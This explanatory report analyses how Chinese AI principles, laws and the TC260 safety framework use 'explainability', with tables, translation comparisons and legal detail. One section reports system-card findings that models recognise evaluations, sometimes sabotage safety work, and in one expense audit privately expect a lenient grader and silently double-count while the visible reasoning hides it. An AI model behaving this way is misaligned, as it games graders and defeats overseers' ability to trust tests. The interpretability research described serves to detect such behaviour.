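# Explainability and interpretability in Chinese AI safety governance documents

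## Two meanings of interpretability and the Chinese words for them

Explainability (可解释性, *kě jiěshì xìng*) is one of the properties that Chinese regulators, standards bodies and companies ask of AI systems. Loosely, it is the degree to which people can understand what a system does and why. Official Chinese documents have included it since at least 2019. The concern has a technical basis. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of millions or billions of numbers that a training process adjusts automatically. An engineer can inspect every one of those numbers and still not know why the system gave one answer rather than another.

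National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a Chinese standards body, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 (Framework 1.0) and a revision a year later (Framework 2.0). Framework 1.0 lists "risks of explainability" first among the risks of models and algorithms, ahead of bias, weak robustness, theft and tampering, unreliable output and adversarial attack.

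This placement could mean that Chinese officials want what many safety researchers want, a way to look inside a model and check it before anyone trusts it. It could also reflect the demand for explanations of automated decisions, which the same word covers. That demand has a quite different purpose and long predates today's worries about models that hide their tendencies. A paragraph of reasons can satisfy it, whereas checking a model's internals depends on research that is still unfinished.

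### A refused loan, and a test that the model may recognise

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications, and a rejected applicant wants to know why. If the system counted a missed payment that never happened, she can ask the bank to correct the record. If it used a factor the law forbids, she can complain, and a court or regulator can work out who is responsible. Some sector-specific US laws already require such explanations. *Can AI Explain Itself?*, by the law firm Wiley, gives credit decisions as the example.

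This is the **accountability sense** of interpretability, which means explaining an output or decision so that people can contest it, correct it or assign responsibility for it. It does not require anyone to understand the network. The bank could rerun the application with a higher income, or without the missed payment, and report which change reverses the decision. The explanation must be accurate, because changing the wrong thing would not help the applicant.

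The **safety-verification sense** concerns the model as a whole. Someone examines the model's internals, before or during use, to check whether it has dangerous or hidden tendencies. The usual alternative is behavioural testing, which judges a model by its outputs on chosen inputs, but this is less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an example. (Anthropic is a US AI company, and a system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests.) The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether the model would continue work that sabotaged safety research, and it actively did so in only 2 of 1,482 samples. But every model the institute tested could distinguish its evaluations from real deployment data when prompted, so the institute could not be confident that the good result would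 carry over to real use.

Asking the model whether it suspects a test has limited use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for another model, Claude Mythos 5, describes awareness of evaluation as significant and "not always verbalized". So the company looks at the activations, the numbers that a network computes at each step as it processes a text.

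Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes one way to do this, called activation steering. In outline, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, one that looks like tests and one that looks like ordinary use, and record the activations for each. The difference between the two sets of activations is a direction, a list of numbers that represents the concept "this is a test". While the model works on a new task, the researchers add or subtract that direction at every position in the text to strengthen or weaken the concept, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

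Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and measure the effect on its behaviour in "honeypot" scenarios, which give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave. In February 2026, Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.6, testing for deception, sycophancy and harmful behaviour by agents. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* relays the main finding that inhibiting these representations modestly increased some forms of misaligned behaviour (conduct the developer did not intend). Some of the model's good conduct therefore depended on recognising the test, though apparently not much. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the effect was not yet distorting the evaluations badly, and expected later models to recognise tests better but mention it less. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude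 Sonnet 5 only partly fits that expectation. Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely separate evaluations from real use and that the behavioural effects remained modest, but also that the model mentioned its suspicions more often than its predecessors did.

Other methods read activations without altering them. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. In one case, the model was auditing expenses, and the prompt didn't mention grading. The model identified two policy rules that applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. Its visible reasoning included a plan to add both charges and note the overlap, while the translated activations at that point included phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient". The final output gave the double-counted total without the note. From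 the visible text alone, this would have looked like a careless omission, with no hint of a grader.

Anthropic took those activations from an earlier training snapshot, not the released model, and mostly from transcripts that its monitors had already flagged. The translations also need care, because Anthropic warns that such a tool "may confabulate details". It treats a concept as well supported when it recurs across many positions in the text. Anthropic also calls the technique non-mechanistic, although "mechanistic interpretability" is often used loosely for any look inside a model. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* reserves the term for reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. A developer can do safety verification with cruder tools than reverse engineering.

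### Four questions to put to a text

Policy documents seldom specify which meaning applies, but readers can usually narrow it down by asking who receives the explanation, what it explains, when they receive it, and which decision depends on it. The table gives typical answers and includes a column for **supervisory disclosure**, information about an algorithm that a company gives to a state regulator.

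| | Accountability sense | Safety-verification sense | Supervisory disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it? | The affected person, a court, an investigator | The developer's safety staff or an outside evaluator | A state regulator |
| What does it explain? | One output, decision or fault | The model's internal workings and tendencies | The algorithm's purpose, type and safeguards, usually in the company's own words |
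| When? | After the decision or fault | Before release, or during use and ahead of any harm | At launch, after major changes, or on demand |
| Which decision depends on it? | Whether to correct the result, and who answers for it | Whether to trust, release or restrict the model | Whether to accept the filing, inspect the company or order changes |

Supervisory disclosure needs its own column because it fits badly under either accountability or safety verification. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, observed in 2022 that transparency can help either a user or a regulator understand how a system reached a result. What the regulator learns, however, may never reach the user. Since March 2022, China has required providers of certain recommendation algorithms to file details, including a self-assessment report, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC),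 the country's internet regulator. The public registry shows only part of each filing, so a person with a grievance gets little from it, and the filing requirement doesn't oblige anyone to examine the network's internal workings.

The columns can overlap. A regulator that required an analysis of a model's activations before allowing its release would receive safety verification in the form of a disclosure. The question about the decision is the best guide in such cases, because the same technical material can serve several purposes. For example, an account of which inputs mattered most may help a loan applicant or an engineer looking for a bug.

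Many clauses cover only one or two of the questions. In Framework 1.0, for instance, TC260 asks for clear explanation of the "internal structure" and "output results" of AI systems but does not say who should receive the explanation. When a text specifies neither the recipient nor the decision, it is better to leave open which of the two meanings applies.

### The Chinese vocabulary

可解释性 consists of 可 ("can"), 解释 ("explain" or "interpret") and 性 (the equivalent of "-ness" or "-ability"), and can mean either "explainability" or "interpretability". Chinese researchers who need to separate the two often add the English word in brackets. The official English versions of TC260's Framework, released alongside the Chinese, use "explainability". To an English-speaking specialist, that word suggests reasons for decisions more than research on models' internals, but the Chinese word doesn't suggest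 one over the other.

Chinese writers can refer specifically to mechanistic interpretability, but the term for it has not settled. Thoughtworks' *Gemma Scope* (2025), a page by a technology consultancy, uses 机械解释性 (机械 means "mechanical"). Seven Mental's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, on a personal site, uses 机制可解释性 (机制 means "mechanism"), which is closer to the English sense. Neither source is authoritative, but they show that usage varies. The second term adds a qualifier to 可解释性, the ordinary word for explainability, so 可解释性 alone in a policy text can include work on model internals without singling it out.

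Four other words often appear near it:

- **透明** (*tòumíng*) is "transparent". It usually concerns disclosure: that a user is dealing with an AI system, what the system is for, what its limits are. A company can be transparent in this way about a model that nobody understands.
- **可追溯** (*kě zhuīsù*) is "traceable", meaning that people can follow an output or fault back to its source and to the party responsible. Logs, version records and labels on generated content can achieve a good deal of this without any insight into the network. Where explainability and traceability appear together, the accountability sense becomes more likely.
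- **可控** (*kěkòng*) is "controllable". In writing on AI it generally means that people can direct, correct or stop a system. Chinese technology policy also uses it for control over supply: 自主可控, "independent and controllable", describes technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. A sentence that calls for "controllable AI" may have either in view.
- **安全** (*ānquán*) is both "safety" and "security".

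The last of these, 安全, causes the most trouble in translation. TC260 translates it as "security" in its own name (网络安全, "Cybersecurity") but as "safety" in the title of its Framework (人工智能安全, "AI Safety"). The English text of Framework 1.0 switches between the two, and one heading reads "Safety and security risks".

American usage distinguishes safety from security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has separate entries for "safe" and "secure" in *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary 2023 guidance on AI risk. Under defined conditions, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. A Chinese clause that calls for explainability in the name of 安全 (safety or security) could be about accidents, attackers, national security or all of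 them, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding text.

### The English terms are no tidier

The confusion also exists in English, even though English has two words and NIST defines both. NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". As a rule of thumb, it adds that transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

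NIST's definitions are nearly the reverse of how AI safety researchers use the terms. The researchers use "interpretability" to mean the study of a network's internal mechanisms, which is closer to NIST's "explainability". NIST's "interpretability" is closer to what the loan applicant wants.

Even explainability as NIST defines it does not amount to safety verification. NIST suggests addressing a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions in a way that suits the reader's role, knowledge and skill. It also notes that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit, so explanations can also serve engineers. But for checking that a system is safe, NIST lists simulation, testing in the intended setting, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut the system down or modify it, and does not include examining a model's internals.

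NIST's own usage has also changed. Its *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) grouped all three terms under how people perceive AI systems. Transparency meant that the output was sufficient to evaluate compliance, and interpretability meant that people could use the output to make a meaningful decision. Two years later, transparency concerned what happened in the system, and NIST had moved it to an entry shared with accountability.

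The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, uses one word, explainability, with a clear meaning. In the rationale for the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, it means that people affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it. They should get easy-to-understand information, including the main factors and logic where practicable, so that anyone harmed by the outcome can challenge it. The OECD also suggests explaining why similar-looking circumstances led to different results. For example, a refused applicant might want to know why a neighbour was approved.

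By the four questions, this is almost entirely the accountability sense. The explanation is for the affected person, it covers one outcome, and it helps that person decide whether to challenge the outcome. The OECD also limits what it asks for. Transparency generally does not extend to source code or proprietary datasets, and the OECD accepts that explainability may reduce accuracy, threaten privacy or security, and impose costs on small firms. These limits would make little sense for a developer examining its own model, because that examination need not disclose anything to anyone.

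A translator will probably translate the OECD's "explainability" and NIST's "explainability" and "interpretability" all as 可解释性, which is correct by dictionary definitions.

### Who issues what, and what binds

Several kinds of organization issue Chinese documents on AI, and a sentence about explainability that binds companies in one document may not bind anyone in another.

Laws from the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee are binding, as are administrative regulations from the State Council (the central government) and formal rules from the CAC and the ministries, which often issue them jointly. Ministries and their expert committees also publish principles and ethical norms as guidance.

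Companies must follow mandatory national standards, whose numbers begin with GB. Recommended standards, marked GB/T, are voluntary, but companies may have to follow them when a law, a contract or a regulator's checklist refers to them. TC260 drafts many of the standards for AI. Its standard on labelling AI-generated content has been mandatory since September 2025.

The AI Safety Governance Framework ranks below all of these. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that the CAC guided the project and that two organisations under it, TC260 and CNCERT (the national computer emergency response centre), released Framework 2.0. Experts from research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The document is not binding, and neither are the safety commitments that companies have signed through the Artificial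 Intelligence Industry Alliance or the risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to write, though a company or laboratory may hold itself to what it has published.

The Framework is non-binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's guidance, but expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does. The early record supports this. Within four months of Framework 1.0's release, TC260 had a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after Framework 2.0's release, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on categorising and grading AI risks.

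## Explanation in Chinese AI principles and law, 2019 to 2023

Explainability first appeared in official Chinese texts on AI about five years before TC260 put it first among the risks of models and algorithms. The word 可解释性 (explainability) is common in non-binding statements of principle and rare in binding laws and rules, though those laws and rules require particular companies to explain particular things.

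The laws and the principles appear to differ in purpose as well as in force. The laws largely treat explainability as a matter of accountability or disclosure to regulators, though a few articles come closer to safety verification. The principles largely connect explainability with control of AI, without specifying how anyone would check it.

### Explainability under the heading of control

In June 2019, China's National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee published eight principles for "responsible AI", *新一代人工智能治理原则* (*Governance Principles for New Generation AI*). Explainability appears in the fifth principle, 安全可控 ("safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable"), under which AI systems should continuously improve their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and gradually become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. The same principle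 covers robustness and the capacity to assess and control AI safety.

The committee has separate items on fairness and responsibility, and neither mentions explainability. The first is about removing bias from data and algorithms, and the second recommends accountability mechanisms and telling people about risks. The eighth principle recommends continued research on the risks of more advanced AI, also without mentioning explainability.

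*China Daily* published an English version in the committee's name, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which translates 可解释性 as "interpretability". *Translation* (2019), by DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, uses "explainability". In the committee's English version, systems should become more interpretable "to make the systems more traceable, trustworthy, and easier to audit and monitor". The Chinese lists these qualities as further goals for systems to reach gradually (逐步实现), without presenting explainability as the means. The English therefore gives explainability a clearer purpose, and one closer to accountability, than the Chinese does.

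In September 2021, the same committee issued *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (*Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*). Explainability appears in Article 12, in the chapter on research and development, under the heading 增强安全透明 ("strengthen safety and transparency"). The article repeats most of the 2019 list and adds 可理解性 ("understandability"), without defining how it differs from explainability. It also adds the goals of making systems gradually more verifiable (可验证) and predictable (可预测).

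"Verifiable" is the closest term in any of the principles to the safety-verification sense, but Article 12 doesn't specify who verifies, what they look for or how. A developer could reasonably claim to have verified a system by testing its outputs without examining its internals.

The norms cover human control separately, in Article 3. People should be able to decline an AI service, withdraw from an interaction or halt a system at any time, and AI should always remain under human control. Using these powers does not require understanding the system. Separate articles cover bias and notice to users. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the norms specify no enforcement method or punishment.

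President Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, which the foreign ministry publishes, covers explainability in a paragraph that begins with testing and assessment based on risk levels. It says that R&D entities (研发主体) should improve the "explainability and predictability" of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". TC260 later paired explainability with predictability again in Framework 1.0. Fairness has its own paragraph in the initiative, and so do ethics and accountability.

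In the Chinese text of this passage, developers are to "continuously" (不断) improve explainability. The ministry's English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, omits that word. The Chinese clause is weaker than it looks in English, because continuous improvement sets no level that a developer must reach before release.

The principles answer only some of the four questions. They apply explainability to AI systems in general rather than to single decisions, and the 2021 norms apply it to design and implementation as well as application. Both answers suggest that the purpose is safety verification, but every one of these texts also mentions traceability and auditing in the same sentence, which suggests accountability. None of them identifies who receives the explanation or which decision depends on it. The headings and surrounding words show that explainability is supposed to help with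 control, but not how it would help.

The requirements may be vague partly because nobody knew how to meet stricter ones. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach"), a 2024 consultation draft by researchers at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, takes roughly this position, arguing that only further scientific research can resolve the unexplainability of deep learning. It also explicitly links understanding a model to keeping control of it, a link the official principles only suggest by mentioning the two together. The draft warns that if companies deploy large models before people fully understand and control them, especially in systems that act on the physical world, the resulting risks may be impossible to foresee or trace. It is not government policy, and Alibaba, which sells such models, has an interest in the draft's argument against regulating too early.

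### Who owes an explanation to whom

Three binding texts matter most. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the Personal Information Protection Law, *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), in August 2021, and it took effect that November. The CAC and three other agencies then issued rules on recommendation algorithms, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), in force since March 2022. According to *Translation* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), an earlier draft left their administration to the CAC. The CAC and six other bodies later issued interim measures on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), which took effect in August 2023.

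The table applies the four questions to their main duties of explanation and disclosure.

| Provision | Who owes it? | Who receives it? | What does it explain? | When? | Which decision depends on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information law, Art. 24 | The organisation that made the automated decision | The affected person | A decision with a major effect on that person's rights and interests | On request | Whether to contest it, or refuse a decision made only by machine |
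| Algorithm rules, Art. 16 | The provider | Users and the public | That the service uses recommendation algorithms, and their basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms | While the service operates | Whether to use the service or switch recommendations off |
| Algorithm rules, Art. 17 | The provider | By implication, the affected user | An algorithm's major effect on a user's rights and interests | After the effect | Who bears responsibility |
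| Algorithm rules, Art. 24 | Providers able to sway opinion or mobilise people | The CAC | The service, its field, the algorithm type and a self-assessment | Within ten working days of launch | Whether to register the filing |
| Generative AI measures, Art. 10 | The provider | The public | Intended users, settings and purposes | While the service operates | Whether and how to use the service |
| Generative AI measures, Art. 19 | The provider | Government inspectors | Training data, labelling rules and algorithm mechanisms | On demand | Whether to order corrections or suspend the service |

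Article 17 of the algorithm rules uses explanation in the accountability sense, requiring in a single clause that a provider whose algorithm has a major effect on users explain it and "bear the corresponding responsibility" ("承担相应责任"). Article 4 of the generative AI measures is too general for the table. It requires effective measures to make services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable, but does not specify an explanation or who should receive one.

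Of the three texts, only the algorithm rules contain the word 可解释性, and only in Article 12. The article encourages (鼓励) providers to make their rules for searching, ranking, selecting, pushing and displaying content more transparent and explainable, in order to avoid harm to users and reduce disputes. This use is also close to the accountability sense, and it concerns the rules of a service more than the internal workings of a model.

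Providers face no direct penalty for ignoring Article 12, because the two articles on penalties list most of their duties by number but omit this one. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, also leaves Article 12 out of its summary of the rules' main demands, though it includes the duty to explain the basic logic of recommendations to users.

### The right in Article 24

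Article 24 would cover the refused loan applicant. The law defines automated decision-making as the use of computer programs to assess someone's habits, interests, finances, health or credit status and make a decision. If the decision has a major effect on the applicant's rights and interests, she can demand that the lender "give an explanation" (予以说明). She can also refuse a decision made by automated means alone.

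The official English translation of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) is looser than the Chinese in two places. It lets a person "request clarification", which could mean only asking for the decision to be restated in plainer words. The Chinese term, 说明, can also mean giving an account of something. The English also covers decisions that "may have" a significant impact, whereas the Chinese covers only those that do (有重大影响). Someone who read only the English might expect a weaker explanation, but in more cases.

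Other articles give the right some practical support. Companies must set up a convenient way for people to make requests. If a company refuses a request, it must give reasons, and the person can then sue. According to a committee report printed with the law, legislators added the right to sue only in the last days before the vote. People can also have inaccurate data corrected.

Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law may matter as much for explainability as Article 24. When a company's handling of personal information causes harm, the company must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. A bank that can't reconstruct why it refused a loan might struggle to prove this, so banks have a reason to keep logs, test results and records of human review.

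The law also requires a company, before using personal information for automated decisions, to assess whether its purpose and methods are lawful and necessary, how they affect people, and whether its safeguards match the risk. The company must keep the report for at least three years, and regulators can inspect records and equipment. Like safety verification, this assessment happens in advance, but it covers the use of personal information, and a company could complete it without examining the model's internals.

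The history of Article 24 suggests that legislators were concerned about companies treating people unfairly, which can happen even when engineers fully understand the algorithm. Legislators added the article's ban on unreasonable price differences late, after the public complained about 大数据杀熟, the use of data on existing customers to overcharge them.

### Explanations for the regulator

The filing system, by contrast, applies to services with "舆论属性或者社会动员能力", literally "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The trigger is a service's potential influence on the public. A model's opacity or dangerous abilities would not trigger a filing on their own. In January 2023, a separate set of rules extended the system to deep synthesis, meaning AI-generated text, sound, images and virtual characters. According to Xie and colleagues, the companies that provide the underlying technology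 must also file.

A filing under the algorithm rules includes the provider's name, the form of service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the provider proposes to make public. If the materials are complete, the CAC or its provincial office must register the filing within 30 working days and publish it. At this stage, the rules do not require officials to find the explanation convincing. The same authorities can later inspect the service and order changes, and they can revoke a registration that a provider obtained by hiding facts or submitting false materials.

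The generative AI measures use the same filing procedure and add a security assessment. Tsinghua and Alibaba's paper reports 117 completed model filings by April 2024 and describes filing as the industry's main route to compliance. It mentions several requirements, including a bank of at least 4,000 test questions with a pass rate of at least 95%. These questions test behaviour, so a model could pass without anyone examining its activations.

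Article 19 of the measures comes closest to requiring an explanation of the model itself. When inspectors ask, a provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and its 算法机制机理, "algorithm mechanisms and principles". An inspector might read the last phrase broadly to include the computations inside a network. But a company that can describe the network's design and training may be unable to explain a particular behaviour. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

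The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This gap matters for safety because Article 19 may not yet apply to a new model before its release, when a laboratory would most want to know whether the model has hidden tendencies.

Article 8 of the algorithm rules fits the accountability reading least well. It requires providers to regularly "审核、评估、验证" (review, assess and verify) their algorithm mechanisms, models, data and results, and Article 31 sets penalties for failing to do so. By the four questions, this duty is quite close to safety verification, because the company checks the model itself, repeatedly, without waiting for a complaint. But the concerns the article names are more ordinary. It bars providers from using models that encourage addiction or excessive spending, or that otherwise break the law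 or violate ethics. A company could look for most of this in user data. The article does not specify a method, so a company could comply by examining the model's internals but would not have to.

Penalties also differ greatly. The personal information law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's previous-year turnover for serious violations. The algorithm rules set their own fines at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. These apply only where no other law provides a penalty and the provider has either refused to correct the problem or committed a serious violation. Such a fine would be negligible for a large platform, though an order to suspend updates could cost it more.

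### What happens when someone asks

Figures on how often people invoke Article 24 or succeed when they do are hard to find. Legal scholars and court staff have mostly written about how unclear the article is. An Jincheng (2023) calls it too general and abstract to answer some key questions in *算法透明层次论* ("On the Layers of Algorithmic Transparency").

An Jincheng is more optimistic about the technology than the researchers at Tsinghua and Alibaba, and argues that rapid progress in explainable AI provides a technical basis for opening the "black box". The article distinguishes model-centred from user-centred transparency, which the law doesn't do. It also distinguishes models that are transparent by design from explanations produced afterwards.

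Courts have also had trouble with Article 24. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen work at the Changning District People's Court in Shanghai, Zhao in the division that hears commercial internet cases. In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* (2024), they read the article's last paragraph as a right to request an explanation of an algorithm. They find that its content is vague and that there are no rules for applying it, so judicial review of such explanations lacks consistent standards (失范).

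They propose a four-step test for judges. The judge would first decide whether the effect on the person was major enough, then whether the content of the explanation was lawful, reasonable and within proper limits, then how much detail the situation calls for, and finally liability under ordinary civil law. The proposal is meant to fill gaps in the law and is not settled practice, but it indicates what people close to the cases think the right is for. The test concerns one person, one decision and the resulting liability, and a judge could apply it without knowing much about the network's internals.

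In August 2023, TC260, then under an earlier name, tried to add some practical details with a draft standard on automated decisions that use personal information. According to Mok (2023), in *Secretariat of the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, Information Security Technology*, the draft included guidance on how to inform the individuals concerned. It would also have required companies and algorithm developers to build an interface and tools for people to interact with the system.

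Regulators have meanwhile restricted harmful algorithm practices without waiting for better explanations of how the algorithms work. In January 2026 they issued a trial "negative list" of forbidden practices for services such as food delivery, ride-hailing and online travel. The targets include discriminatory allocation of orders, unfair pricing and excessive penalties for delivery workers. Inspectors can identify excessive penalties from the fines themselves, without an explanation of the algorithm. The CAC held a meeting on 3 February to advance the trial, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed trial implementation of negative list of algorithms* (2026). In May the CAC claimed tangible progress in its own campaign, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026).

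### Changes up to 2026

The older principles lacked a body that receives information about a system and makes a decision about it, and new rules on ethics review could provide one. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments issued trial measures, which the blog post *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) reproduces in machine translation. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* describes the preceding draft, under which committees would review AI projects and follow up on approved ones, generally at least once every 12 months, or at least every six months for activities that also needed a second review by outside experts. The draft's scope included highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings with safety or health risks. Such a committee could ask for evidence from a model's internals, but it could also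 accept documents and test results.

On 3 July 2026 the CAC proposed rewriting the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, the general regulation for online services. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reports that the draft would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94 and bring AI and platforms into a single set of rules. Mok's *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services* (2026) highlights a duty to keep verifying users' account information. The 2022 algorithm rules cite the existing Measures as part of their legal basis, so the CAC may have to revisit the filing and explanation duties in those rules if the new version takes effect.

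## How the 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework treats opacity

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024 in Guangzhou, at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week (Xinhua, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI*, 2024). The committee wrote it to implement the previous year's Global AI Governance Initiative. The committee describes the document as technical guidance (Qiu, *Governance framework promotes AI security*, 2024), and DataGuidance's *China* describes it as a general risk assessment with guidance for different roles.

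In the Framework, TC260 treats poor explainability as a risk and proposes measures against it. The document also assigns tasks to developers, service providers and users, and ends with a table that matches each risk to its measures. This format conveys more about the purpose of explainability than the earlier principles did, since they mostly listed the term among other good qualities.

The framework divides risks into "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself (its models, its data and the systems that run it), and application risks, which arise when people use AI. Application risks include cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The framework treats poor explainability as an inherent risk and AI escaping human control as an ethical application risk. They therefore appear in different halves of the document, which affects how much we can learn from the closing table.

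### The risk entry

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers opacity in clause 3.1.1(a), under the heading "Risks of explainability". According to the official English version, AI algorithms, especially deep learning, have complex internal workings, and their "black-box or grey-box" inference "results in unpredictable and untraceable outputs". (An observer can see only the inputs and outputs of a black box, but can also see part of what happens in between with a grey box.) If errors occur, people will struggle to correct them quickly or to "trace their origins for accountability".

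Both of these practical problems, fixing the output and establishing who is responsible, arise after a fault. This matches the accountability sense almost word for word. Only "unpredictable" also applies before release, since a developer who can't predict a model's outputs already has a problem then. But TC260 doesn't warn that an opaque model could have a dangerous tendency nobody has noticed, or that it could pass its tests for the wrong reasons.

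The official English may overstate the complaint. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners hosts another English version of TC260's text, apparently a separate translation from the Chinese. It has no official standing, but the differences are informative:

| | Official English | Unofficial English |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Risks of explainability" | "Poor Interpretability" |
| How certain the effect is | The process "results in" such outputs | It "may result in" them |
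| The outputs | "unpredictable and untraceable" | "difficult to predict or attribute precisely" |
| After an anomaly | Hard to "trace their origins for accountability" | Hard to "trace accountability" |

If the unofficial version is more faithful, the original describes a possible difficulty, which the official English presents as a certain impossibility. The difference between "attribute" and "trace" matters more for the meaning of explainability. Attributing an output means finding what caused it, such as a feature of the input, a flaw in the training data or some part of the network, whereas tracing accountability means finding the person or company that must answer for it. The official version uses "trace" for both, so an English reader could easily conclude that the whole clause is about responsibility. The unofficial version uses separate verbs, so the clause can also be read as describing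 an engineering problem, though one that still arises only after an output exists.

### The technical measures

The framework's main response to opacity is in clause 4.1.1(a), where TC260 asks for constant improvement in explainability and predictability. The aim is to explain clearly an AI system's internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces and output results.

Some of these four are harder to explain than others. Technical interfaces are the points where other software connects to the system, and a company can explain them in ordinary product documentation. It can also describe internal structure fairly easily if the phrase means the network's design, such as its size and the arrangement of its layers, but explaining what the trained network's parts do would require research that is still unfinished. "Reasoning logic" is similarly ambiguous and could mean a general account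 of how such systems reach answers or the particular computation behind one answer. The refused loan applicant would want an explanation of output results.

The end of the clause is stricter, saying that the explanation should be one "accurately reflecting the process by which AI systems produce outcomes". Many common kinds of explanation would not meet this standard. Rerunning the loan application shows which change reverses the decision, but not how the network made it. A model's written reasoning can also fall short, as it did in Anthropic's expense audit. Read literally, the phrase requires something close to mechanistic interpretability.

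However, TC260 asks only for continuous improvement, as the Initiative does, and sets no level that a system must reach. The introduction to the technical measures addresses developers, service providers and users together, so the clause doesn't assign the work to any one of them.

The Initiative demanded human control immediately after mentioning explainability and predictability. Clause 4.1.1(a) of the Framework omits that demand. TC260 instead places it in the guidelines for users in key areas, who should ensure that AI products operate under human authorisation and control.

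Clause 4.1.3(a), on transparency, calls for properly disclosing the principles, capacities, application scenarios and safety risks of AI products and clearly labeling their outputs. Most of this is product information that a company can provide without studying how the model works internally. But a company can disclose only the safety risks it has found, and finding them might require examining the model's internals. TC260 does not specify how to find them, and the word "properly" gives the company some discretion over how much to disclose.

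### Research, and who has to do what

Chapter 5 moves from technical measures to governance. In clause 5.6, TC260 calls for research on AI explainability, covering the transparency, trustworthiness and error correction of AI decisions. It suggests approaching this through machine learning theory, training methods and human-computer interaction. Work on theory could include studying a network's internals, while work on human-computer interaction is more likely to help users understand what they see on a screen. The stated aim is to prevent "malicious consequences resulting from unintended decisions made by AI systems".

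A separate clause, 5.2, covers traceability. TC260 proposes digital certificates for AI systems that serve the public, and visible and hidden labels on their output, so that users can judge where content came from. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) opened with this traceability system and the plan to manage AI applications by category and risk level, rather than with explainability. It also reported that Gao Lin, who directs the CAC's Cyber Security Coordination Bureau, had called the Framework one of the government's "landmark achievements".

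Chapter 6 gives separate guidelines to four groups. If TC260 wanted companies to check a model's internals before trusting it, the ten guidelines for developers would be the obvious place to ask. They cover a good deal:

- Developers should assess bias and produce "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", meaning methods that keep a model's behaviour in line with human values.
- They should test regularly, with varied datasets that cover all kinds of application scenarios.
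- They should use manual, automated and mixed methods, including simulations in a sandbox (an isolated environment), to "fully test and verify models".
- They should write detailed test reports with plans for improvement, and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version.

None of the ten guidelines calls for developers to explain a model or examine its internals. The word "verify" appears in a guideline about testing, so a developer could reasonably take it to mean behavioural testing.

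Under 6.2(d) of the framework, service providers should make sure users understand how accurate a product is, and "prepare explanatory plans when AI decisions exert significant impact". The trigger resembles that of Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, but 6.2(d) covers only the provider's plan for giving an explanation, and gives nobody a right to demand one. TC260 doesn't say what the plan should contain or whether an affected person who isn't the product's user can ask for it.

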